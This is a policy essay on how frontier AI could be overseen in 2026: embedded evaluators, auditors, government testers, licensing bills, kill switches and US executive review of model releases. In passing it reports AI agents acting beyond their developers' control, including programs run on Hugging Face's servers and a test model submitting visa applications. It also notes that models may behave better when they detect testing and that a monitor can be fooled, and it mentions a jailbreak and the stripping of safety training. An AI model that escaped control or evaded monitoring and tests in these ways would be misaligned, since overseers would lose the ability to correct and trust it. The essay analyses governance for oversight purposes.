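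The study still showed why somebody should read the private documents. Anthropic's public report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, but of less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was defensible, but it sounded more certain than the company was.

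Preparing for outside scrutiny can itself uncover problems. Anthropic found the fourth of its break-ins while collecting records for METR, after an earlier search of about 141,000 records had missed it.

Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that the comparison fails because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

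In its published reviews, METR twice told Anthropic that its arguments were inadequate, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too friendly. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer. METR can describe a problem, but neither METR nor the public can make Anthropic fix it, and Anthropic could end the arrangement after an embarrassing report. Ending it would damage Anthropic's reputation somewhat, but that is a weak deterrent for a company that believes it is falling behind its competitors.

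Deep access also gives attackers another target. METR has reported two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. A successful theft would do more harm now that its staff can see the inner workings of two leading companies.

### Auditors approved by government

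A law that made audits compulsory could stop companies from dismissing their examiners. Illinois already requires independent audits of large developers. Under a broader proposal, the government would set safety goals and approve private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to check whether developers meet those goals. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and Dean Ball supports a version that the nonprofit Fathom has turned into model legislation.

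Supporters of private auditing argue that legislators understand AI less well than the companies do and that fixed rules soon go out of date. They say competing private auditors could hire experts and keep their standards current. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes lawmakers' steps toward such a system. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from July that grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, would require the biggest developers to hire licensed auditors, who would report to federal officials. California's SB 813, which failed, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an approved body. Virginia has told a state commission to study the idea.

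Connecticut is the first state to try using verification organisations. A law from spring 2026 lets its consumer protection department approve up to five of them for a pilot lasting several years. A developer that gets a certificate from one of them can use it as part of its defence in court, but the certificate doesn't fully protect the developer from liability.

Under all these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its auditor. Weil, a law professor, compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Companies that issued securities paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency, so agencies had a reason to be lenient. An AI auditor that wants to be hired again has the same reason. Connecticut's pilot has this flaw too, but a lenient certificate protects the developer less there than it would have under SB 813, because a court can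 still hold the developer liable.

People who favour private auditors often point to Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on electrical goods. Manufacturers pay for its tests, and the system works well. Weil replies that people who buy a toaster are usually the ones a faulty one would hurt, so they care about the mark. If an AI agent attacks another company, the victims are not the developer's customers, so they can't act on their worries by shopping elsewhere.

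The usual remedy is for the government to withdraw approval from auditors who are too lenient. Weil objects that an agency able to check the auditors' technical judgements would need most of the expertise it was supposed to get from the private auditors. This is partly right, but checking a sample of audits takes far fewer experts than doing all of them. Weil would rather have insurers do the auditing, since they would pay for their own mistakes.

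A simpler change would be to stop developers from choosing their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested this in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own environmental auditors (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had someone repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

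AI regulators could copy the random assignment and the common fund as soon as there are enough competent auditors to assign. The repeat measurements are harder to copy. Anyone with the right instrument can measure a chimney's smoke again, but two honest auditors can disagree about whether a model is under control and have no instrument to settle it.

### Government testers

Government bodies avoid the auditor's conflict of interest, because they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. They can also use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking. The best known are Britain's AISI and CAISI in the United States. Both began without legal power to demand access to a model and tested what companies agreed to share. A government can give its testers more power, for example by blocking a release because of their results.

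Lack of money has long been a problem, especially in the United States. Britain gave AISI's forerunner £100 million in 2023. In 2024, Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's forerunner, the US AI Safety Institute, about what Anthropic now spends on computing and infrastructure every two hours. METR, a private nonprofit, raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August. The $100 million a year that the draft Great American AI Act would authorise for CAISI would make a large difference.

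A government could also charge the AI companies. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, is already funded largely by fees from those banks. But an American bank can change its main supervisor by changing its type of charter, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007, so AI companies should all pay a single body that they can't replace with a more lenient one. A levy of 0.1% on Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure would raise about $40 million a year. The levy could also pay for independent auditors.

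Government testing bodies find it harder to get staff than money. A tester has to build tasks that the newest model can't solve, run agents safely and recognise cheating, and people who can do this can earn far more at the companies they would be testing. The small AI Office in Brussels has to cover every frontier developer selling in Europe. Even a well-staffed institute makes mistakes, as AISI's test showed in July. If private evaluators did the routine tests, government staff would have more time to check those tests and to examine the most capable models themselves.

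## Licensing the training and release of models

A tester who finds that a model is dangerous can do little more than report it unless the law lets somebody stop the developer. Under a licensing system, the developer must show that training or releasing a model is safe before doing so. Many proposals are weaker and let the developer go ahead unless the government objects and shows that the model is dangerous. Nobody can yet prove much about how a frontier model will behave, so the side that has to supply the proof will often lose.

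### From application to revocation

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP. The developer applies before training starts, when there is no model to test yet, so officials judge the developer and its plan. They would want to know how much compute the run will use, how the developer protects the weights from theft, how often it will pause training to test the model, and which results would make it stop.

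Once the company wants to use the model internally, officials can ask for tests of dangerous abilities. They would also consider how the company plans to use the model, since one that answers engineers' questions needs fewer precautions than a thousand agents that can change the company's own code. A release licence needs still more evidence, because outsiders will use the model in ways the company hasn't thought of.

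An agency would normally make these decisions, relying on its own testers or on private ones. The law has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Automatic approval would let an overloaded agency pass models without finishing its review, while automatic refusal would let officials block a company by doing nothing. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026), a critique of one federal blueprint, points out that the strength of a testing requirement is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep pace with every release.

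The agency might not need many people if it reviewed only new models. The institute counts roughly five frontier labs. If each submits four models a year and a review takes ten people six weeks, the reviews take 1,200 weeks of work, or about 26 full-time staff. But companies revise their models constantly. If each model had ten revisions that needed an equally long review, the agency would need nearly 290 staff. A licensing law therefore has to define which changes are big enough to need a new review. The July version of the FRONTIER Act gave officials 180 days to write such a definition, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026).

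A licence can come with conditions. The agency might limit the number of AI agents, keep them offline, require specific monitoring or make the licence expire after a year. If the company breaks a condition, or new evidence appears, the agency can suspend or revoke the licence, and the company must switch off the model. The company can appeal to a court. The law should specify whether the model stays off during the appeal, because a court case can easily last longer than a model stays at the frontier.

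### What aircraft, drug and nuclear regulators can measure

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) separately certifies an aircraft's design, its production and each finished aircraft. An airliner's wings must bear one and a half times the greatest load that engineers expect in service. Any failure that would destroy the aircraft must be "extremely improbable", which in practice means about one in a billion per hour of flight. Nobody could fly enough test hours to show this directly, so manufacturers calculate it from the failure rates of the parts. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, the chance that all three fail in the same hour is

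10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁹

An AI developer can also combine several safeguards, such as training the model to behave well, a monitoring program and a sealed test environment. But nobody has reliable failure rates for these safeguards, and they probably aren't independent. If the monitor is a model similar to the one it watches, the same trick may fool both. Suppose the first safeguard fails once in 1,000 hours, and each of the other two fails in one in ten of the cases where the earlier ones have failed. The chance that all three fail is then 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is ten thousand times higher than for the aircraft.

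Drug regulation is in some ways a better comparison, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a drug without anyone knowing exactly how it works. A company has to submit its plan and wait 30 days before first testing a drug on people, and it needs approval before selling it. A standard review of the final application takes about ten months. The evidence comes mainly from trials that randomly assign patients to the drug or a comparison treatment and count outcomes such as heart attacks. But a drug works the same way inside and outside a trial, while a model may behave better than usual when it picks up signs that it is being tested.

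Drug trials miss rare side effects, so the FDA collects reports after approval and has the drug withdrawn if necessary. This works because a bad drug usually harms patients one at a time, and the manufacturer can stop making it. Regulators may not be able to correct a mistake once a model has escaped its developer's control.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has the task most similar to licensing AI models, since it judges accidents that have hardly ever happened. Engineers list the sequences of failures that could melt the fuel and estimate the probability of each step, such as a pump failing and then its backup failing. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor's core is less than one case in 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can make these estimates because they know how much heat the fuel gives off and how the pipes connect. Nobody can write a comparable list for an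 AI agent, which may look for a route that its designers overlooked. Nuclear reviews are also slow. The owners of the Vogtle plant in Georgia applied to build two more reactors in March 2008 and received their licences in February 2012.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* points out that AI testers still "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". It proposes that the government license private verifiers, in the hope that this will attract money and talent to the missing science. Until that happens, an AI licence can certify only that a company has taken precautions officials know how to measure, not that its model is safe. Officials could time how long a company takes to shut down all its agents, plant violations to see how many its monitoring catches, and hire a team to try to steal the weights. Such a drill might well have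 exposed OpenAI's slow monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

### How the idea reached Congress

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI development above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. IBM's Christina Montgomery said at the same hearing that the government should regulate particular uses of AI instead. The subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, included licensing in a framework they published that September.

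Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues published the main academic proposal, *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), between these two events. They argued that governments need safety standards, registration and reporting to keep officials informed, and some way to enforce the standards. Licensing was the strongest enforcement option they discussed, and they thought it could be required for releasing a model or, more restrictively, for developing one.

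ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, went further in *A Narrow Path* (2024), proposing separate licences for training a powerful model, operating a large data centre, and building an application that substantially extends a licensed model. This would make it harder to train a model without a licence, because the developer would also have to find a data centre willing to risk losing its own licence. But many companies that never train a frontier model would have to apply for licences too.

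OpenAI later became less enthusiastic about licensing. In May 2025, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. CSIS describes a similar change in the federal government, which became more concerned about overregulation.

The incidents of July 2026 revived the idea of licensing. In September the advocacy group ARI (2026) and other organisations, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to the Senate asking for binding government standards and more examination of models before companies deploy them, whether internally or externally. By October the Trump administration was approving releases without a statute, which Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, called "de facto" licensing.

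### The bills of December 2026

| Bill | What it covers | Who tests | Who can stop a model | Status and timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Advanced models; the July version had compute, revenue and spending thresholds | Independent verification organisations | The government | House bill; the July version allowed 180 days for writing the main rules |
| MONITOR Act | Release of advanced models | Independent verification organisations | The government, by withholding approval | Announced on 3 December 2026 |
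| SAFE AI Act | Internal and external use of frontier models | Government evaluators inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary | Draft; emergency power almost at once, most other measures after 18 months |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | Nobody, as long as the developer cooperates with testing | Senate bill from September 2025; testing programme within 90 days of enactment |
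| Anthropic's draft | Frontier developers' models and practices | Private evaluators, who can certify themselves | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Leaked in October 2026 |

The first three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of them would override stronger state laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden California's SB 53 and similar laws. The revised version still has no binding federal safety standards, so developers would know less in advance about what might get a model blocked.

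The MONITOR Act comes closest to true licensing, because it would bar anyone from releasing a covered model without approval. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. But it would not cover a model that a company keeps for internal use, such as OpenAI's research model.

The SAFE AI Act would address this gap by having models tested before internal use too. It would also let officials limit how fast a company's AI capabilities grow, and make developers liable for some of their models' unintended actions. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the bill on 19 November, and Beyer said they were still seeking advice on the wording (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Maloy is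 a Republican, which makes this the only bipartisan bill of the three. Bipartisan support matters because most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three but object to the 18-month wait before most of it takes effect. If Congress passed it in January 2027, that would be July 2028. If the compute used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, the largest runs will by then use about 11 times as much compute as in January 2027.

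The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Hawley and Blumenthal, is mainly a way to gather evidence. Developers would have to take part in classified tests and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A developer that refused could not release its model and would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The tests have no pass mark, so a developer that cooperated could release its model even if the model performed very badly.

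The evidence might also be hard to interpret, because the bill's definition of a loss-of-control scenario includes any AI system that "deviates from rules established by human designers", which would cover a chatbot that swears when its instructions forbid it. The compute threshold would be hard to update, since the Energy Secretary could change it only if Congress passed a resolution that became law. Despite these limits, the bill would move quickly, requiring the Secretary to send Congress a detailed plan for permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements, within 360 days.

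### How much the courts should decide

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill doesn't mention appeals, but companies can generally challenge a federal agency's final decision in court without such a provision. The court usually considers whether the agency acted lawfully and had adequate reasons, and leaves much of the technical judgement to the agency.

A draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and that Politico published, would give courts a much larger role. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group,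 objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

This would make it very hard to act on uncertain evidence. Suppose that 2 out of every 100 models are dangerous, and that a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. For every 100 models, it flags on average 1.8 dangerous ones and 9.8 safe ones, so a flagged model has only about a 16% chance of being dangerous. A court that asked whether the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would allow it, even though 16% is an enormous risk if the danger is a catastrophe.

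Hashim does praise the draft's provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the wording on state laws. That wording would also have stopped state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.

Anthropic's caution about government power is understandable. Hashim describes the company as a target of "a capricious executive branch". An administration that controls licences could hold up a critic's model or demand something in exchange for approval. For example, the government demanded a share of Nvidia's H200 sales to China in exchange for permitting them. The usual protection is an independent commission whose members serve fixed terms, but it is weaker than it used to be because President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025.

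A compromise would be to let the agency block a model immediately, but only for about 30 days, after which it would need a court's approval. The court could then ask whether the risk was too high, instead of whether harm was probable. Senate negotiators have discussed a different arrangement, in which the government could block a release and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. As of September, the negotiators hadn't agreed on how much power the government should have (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

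Licensing also raises a free speech problem in the United States, where courts are very suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that encryption source code was speech and that the government's export licensing rules unlawfully restrained it. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it is only weak evidence of how judges might treat AI. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, has listed free expression among the issues it may examine in the draft Great American AI Act.

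The free speech argument is strongest against a ban on publishing weights, although weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that a person can't read. It is much weaker against a licence to train a model or to connect agents to the internet, because such a licence would regulate what a machine does. The Supreme Court has also allowed licensing of speech under strict conditions. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) permitted a state to review films in advance only if it decided quickly and went to court itself to justify a ban. A short block that expires unless a judge approves it would fit those conditions better than an open-ended refusal.

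### Emergency shutdown

The AI Kill Switch Act would create a narrower power than licensing. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026. According to *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm.

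A company can fairly easily obey an order to shut down a model that runs on the company's own servers, by stopping the programs, cancelling the agents' passwords and cutting their network connections. The order fails if agents have copied the weights elsewhere, or if nobody knows which computers they are using. An off switch at OpenAI, for example, would not necessarily have stopped the programs that its agents were already running on Hugging Face's servers.

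In that attack, OpenAI was free to stop its own agents as soon as it understood what they were doing, so a lack of legal power wasn't the main problem. A kill switch is therefore most useful alongside good monitoring and regular practice.

The power to slow a system down is a good idea, because hospitals and other businesses may depend on a model that officials want to restrict. The bill's trigger is more worrying, because any frontier model may soon count as a system that "can" cause catastrophic harm. A hostile administration could then use the power against almost any leading developer. The SAFE AI Act's emergency authority seems safer in this respect, since Jacobs describes it as covering models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

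### Who benefits from a licensing system

Licensing can protect established companies from competition. If an application costs $10 million to prepare, that is about 0.1% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter, but 10% of a start-up's $100 million budget. A high threshold exempts most small developers, but not the few that are about to catch up with the leaders, which are the competitors established companies would most like to delay.

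Regulatory capture is the broader problem of a regulator coming to serve the industry it supervises. It can happen without bribery, because officials may depend on the companies for information or hope to work for them later. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and the agency didn't fully understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. If this can happen with a technology that regulators know how to measure, it can also happen with AI.

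Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that proposals for AI regulation often don't match the harm they are supposed to prevent, and that goals such as safety, competition and privacy can conflict. Licensing is especially vulnerable to this criticism because somebody has to decide what an applicant must prove. Without agreed standards, licensing may exclude newcomers and still let dangerous models through.

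The criticism is a good reason to limit licensing to loss of control and a few other catastrophic risks, but a weaker reason to have no licences at all. Altman's change of mind and Anthropic's draft suggest that leading companies don't simply want strict licences as a barrier against competitors. Companies can also benefit when a captured regulator supervises them too lightly, and leaving AI unlicensed doesn't solve that problem.

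Some remedies are fairly cheap. The agency could publish the reasons for its decisions, bar senior staff from joining a licensed company for a few years after they leave, and use fees from large applicants to pay for testing smaller ones. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that, because there are so few frontier labs, the government could assess them faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors could.

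Delay does harm even if the regulator is completely honest, because it postpones useful work, including the repair of security flaws. If an AI review took ten months, like a standard drug review, the largest training runs would grow almost fourfold in that time at the current rate. Officials could shorten the wait by examining the company's security and monitoring while the model is still training, which took 65 days in the earlier example. But they can't test the finished model until training ends, and a deadline too short for proper tests would defeat the purpose of the licence.

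### Models already in use

When a licensing law takes effect, companies will already be using some of the models it covers. Ordering them to stop at once would disrupt their work and probably lead to lawsuits. A permanent exemption would be worse, because it would reward companies for rushing powerful models into use before the deadline. The SAFE AI Act would give them 18 months to do so. A temporary licence seems best. Companies would register their existing models within a few weeks and could keep using them, with limits on the models' access, until officials reached a decision.

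Unlicensed internal use is hard to detect from outside. Chip records can't show whether a data centre is serving customers or running a secret research model. Inspectors would need access to the company's records, or help from an employee. Senator Schiff backs independent monitors inside AI companies and wants a law that makes every company accept them (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026).

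The law must also cover testing, which can itself be dangerous, as it was in July. A regulator can't demand test results before allowing the first test, so the training licence should set conditions for testing, such as an isolated network and a person who watches the alerts at all times.

### Models that nobody can recall

Revoking a licence works only if somebody can switch the model off. Once a developer has published a model's weights, a regulator can order the developer to delete the file, but everyone who downloaded it still has a copy. Weights can also spread this way when a developer shares them with only a limited group. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had leaked them to the public.

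Users can also remove the safeguards. *BadLlama* (Gade, Lermen and colleagues, 2023) describes undoing the safety training of one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200 while keeping its general abilities. Officials who license an open-weight release therefore have only one chance to judge correctly the most dangerous version that anyone could make from it, including versions that use better tools or more run-time compute than are available on the day of release.

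The Hawley–Blumenthal bill explicitly treats an open-source release as deployment, so the developer would have to join the testing programme first. The developer could then publish the weights whatever the tests found, just as it could deploy any other model.

Open-weight models have benefits. Outside researchers can study them, small companies can build on them without depending on a large competitor, and no single government or company can turn them off. Banning all of them would be excessive, since most are far too weak to escape human control. For the most capable models, a regulator could require the developer to offer access through its own servers for, say, six months before publishing the weights. The public would lose little by waiting, and officials could watch for abilities that the tests missed in the meantime.

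A national licence doesn't bind foreign developers, however. If a Chinese company such as DeepSeek publishes the weights of an equally capable model, Americans can download them, and the American licence will have restrained mainly American developers. The United States could punish companies that host the weights, but it couldn't remove every copy. A strict licence for open weights therefore works only if other countries adopt similar rules, at least those with enough chips to train a frontier model.

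## How the US government came to approve model releases in 2026

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but since June the executive branch had been deciding which frontier models American companies could release, and to whom. Officials used an export control law, a few requests and a series of voluntary agreements.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Executive order on reviewing frontier models | Binds federal agencies, not companies |
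| 12 June | Licence requirement for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Export control law, with civil and criminal penalties |
| 25–26 June | Limits on the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | A request |
| 30 June | End of the controls on Mythos and Fable | The Commerce Department can reimpose them |
| 8 July | Clearance for GPT-5.6 | No public legal basis |
| August | Framework for reviewing models | Voluntary and unpublished |
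| 29 September | Accord with six companies | Voluntary |
| 15 October | Charter of the Super Intelligence Force | No new rules |
| 3 December | Deadlines under the accord | Voluntary |

### From Mythos to a voluntary review

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. At the time, no federal law required the company to let officials examine the model first. Anthropic later said that it was nevertheless in talks with the government by late April.

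Some officials publicly compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", Tech Policy Press reported. President Trump was less keen, and on 21 May he cancelled a signing ceremony because he disliked the text of the order. He told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS.

The president signed a version of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. It gave agencies 60 days to create a classified test of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency would decide how well a model had to do on the test to count as a "covered frontier model". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before any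 other trusted partner received it, and work with officials to choose those partners.

An executive order of this kind instructs federal agencies, so a developer that ignored the framework would have broken no law. The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But another section preserves every power that agencies already had by law, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

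### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer networks.

Three days later, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The department uses the same kind of letter for chip exports. Anthropic now needed a licence before it gave any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a republished Bloomberg report, says that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

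Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called this a recall of a product with hundreds of millions of users. It objected to the order but obeyed. A wilful violation of the export control law can bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

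The letter's legal basis was shaky. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on technologies essential to national security, and on a regulation meant to keep goods away from the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. The department had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. No earlier order under the military intelligence rule had applied to every foreigner. The department had also advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. A bill in Congress would give it power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought it had none.

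A judge might well have accepted these arguments, but Anthropic did not go to court. The 2018 Act exempts most decisions made under it from the usual judicial review of federal agencies, so a challenger has to show a more serious fault, such as that the department exceeded its authority. One of Anthropic's customers, a legal technology company with employees in Canada, sued on that ground.

The public evidence behind the letter also looks weak. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the tests on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws. All eight models it tried on the exploit could write it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5.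 Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable*, a report in the cybersecurity publication CyberScoop, also noted that the abilities were by all accounts not cutting-edge. Officials may have known more than they disclosed, but they have never published their reasons.

### How the controls came off

The department loosened the controls in two stages. In a second letter, on 26 June, it let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5, along with a group of trusted partners, which were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so Mythos 5 came back while Fable 5, a less dangerous version with stronger safeguards, stayed off.

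On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls entirely, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to the public the next day. Under the terms reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed.

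Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, tested both the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. If the old safeguards were that strong, the case for having switched the model off is weaker.

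Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, and to supply staff and computing power for government tests. An order issued ten days before the 12 June letter had made early access voluntary, but the department could now enforce Anthropic's promise by reimposing the controls. Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", the kind of language a licensing agency would use.

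### A request to OpenAI

On 25 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology, had asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6. This was the first time the government had made such a request before a release.

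OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says the government had approved each of them, whereas OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says only that the company had shared their names with the government. OpenAI added that this kind of process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. On 8 July the administration approved a broad launch.

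No public document cites a legal power for any of this, so OpenAI could apparently have launched on 26 June without breaking the law. But Lutnick could then have sent OpenAI the same kind of letter he had sent Anthropic two weeks earlier. Accepting a 12-day preview was much safer than risking a sudden shutdown of unknown length.

The review did not prevent the attack on Hugging Face, which involved GPT-5.6 Sol and came to light eight days after the clearance. Officials had focused on which customers could use the model and whether they could misuse it, not on OpenAI's own tests.

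### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60 days ran out on 1 August. Two days later, the White House said the framework was finished but would not say what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

On 4 August representatives of more than ten companies went to the White House to read the framework for regulating AI models, according to a Chinese news report, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026). Officials showed the details only to those present, who were still discussing whether they needed another meeting. The National Cyber Director, the Treasury Secretary and Lutnick jointly led the work. Five Democratic senators had written to ask how the government would judge models and why it had restricted Anthropic's.

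The framework applied only to closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Officials said they would not ask for voluntary tests of open-weight models for now. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had argued against early restrictions on open-weight models, saying these models increase competition and help defenders. But the exemption leaves out the releases for which prior review matters most, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

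The framework gave the government no new legal power, and a developer could in theory decline to take part. But Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, called it a system of soft compliance, in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

There is good reason to keep the framework's hacking tests secret. If they were public, developers could train their models to pass them, and foreign governments would learn what the United States considers dangerous. Those reasons don't justify keeping the procedure secret as well. Without revealing any test questions, officials could say who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can contest it.

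Secrecy also favours large companies, because a start-up that has never seen the rules can't design its model or plan its launch date around them. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

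### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September Trump signed another executive order, renaming AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). The new name covers AI in general, including systems far weaker than the superintelligence Hinton and Christiano worry about.

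The same day, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with the president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary pledge about internal controls, audits and board oversight. Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", and there is no legal penalty for breaking it.

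Trump also created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it until 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. It agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability". One of its vice chairs, Emil Michael, would build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks.

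The task force first took up the case of an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The task force's leaders warned companies that late notification and inadequate corrections "will not be tolerated", but did not say what would happen to a company that ignored them. They discussed no new laws or rules at the first meeting. Agencies with their own powers could do more, and the day before, the Federal Trade Commission had sent its legal demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

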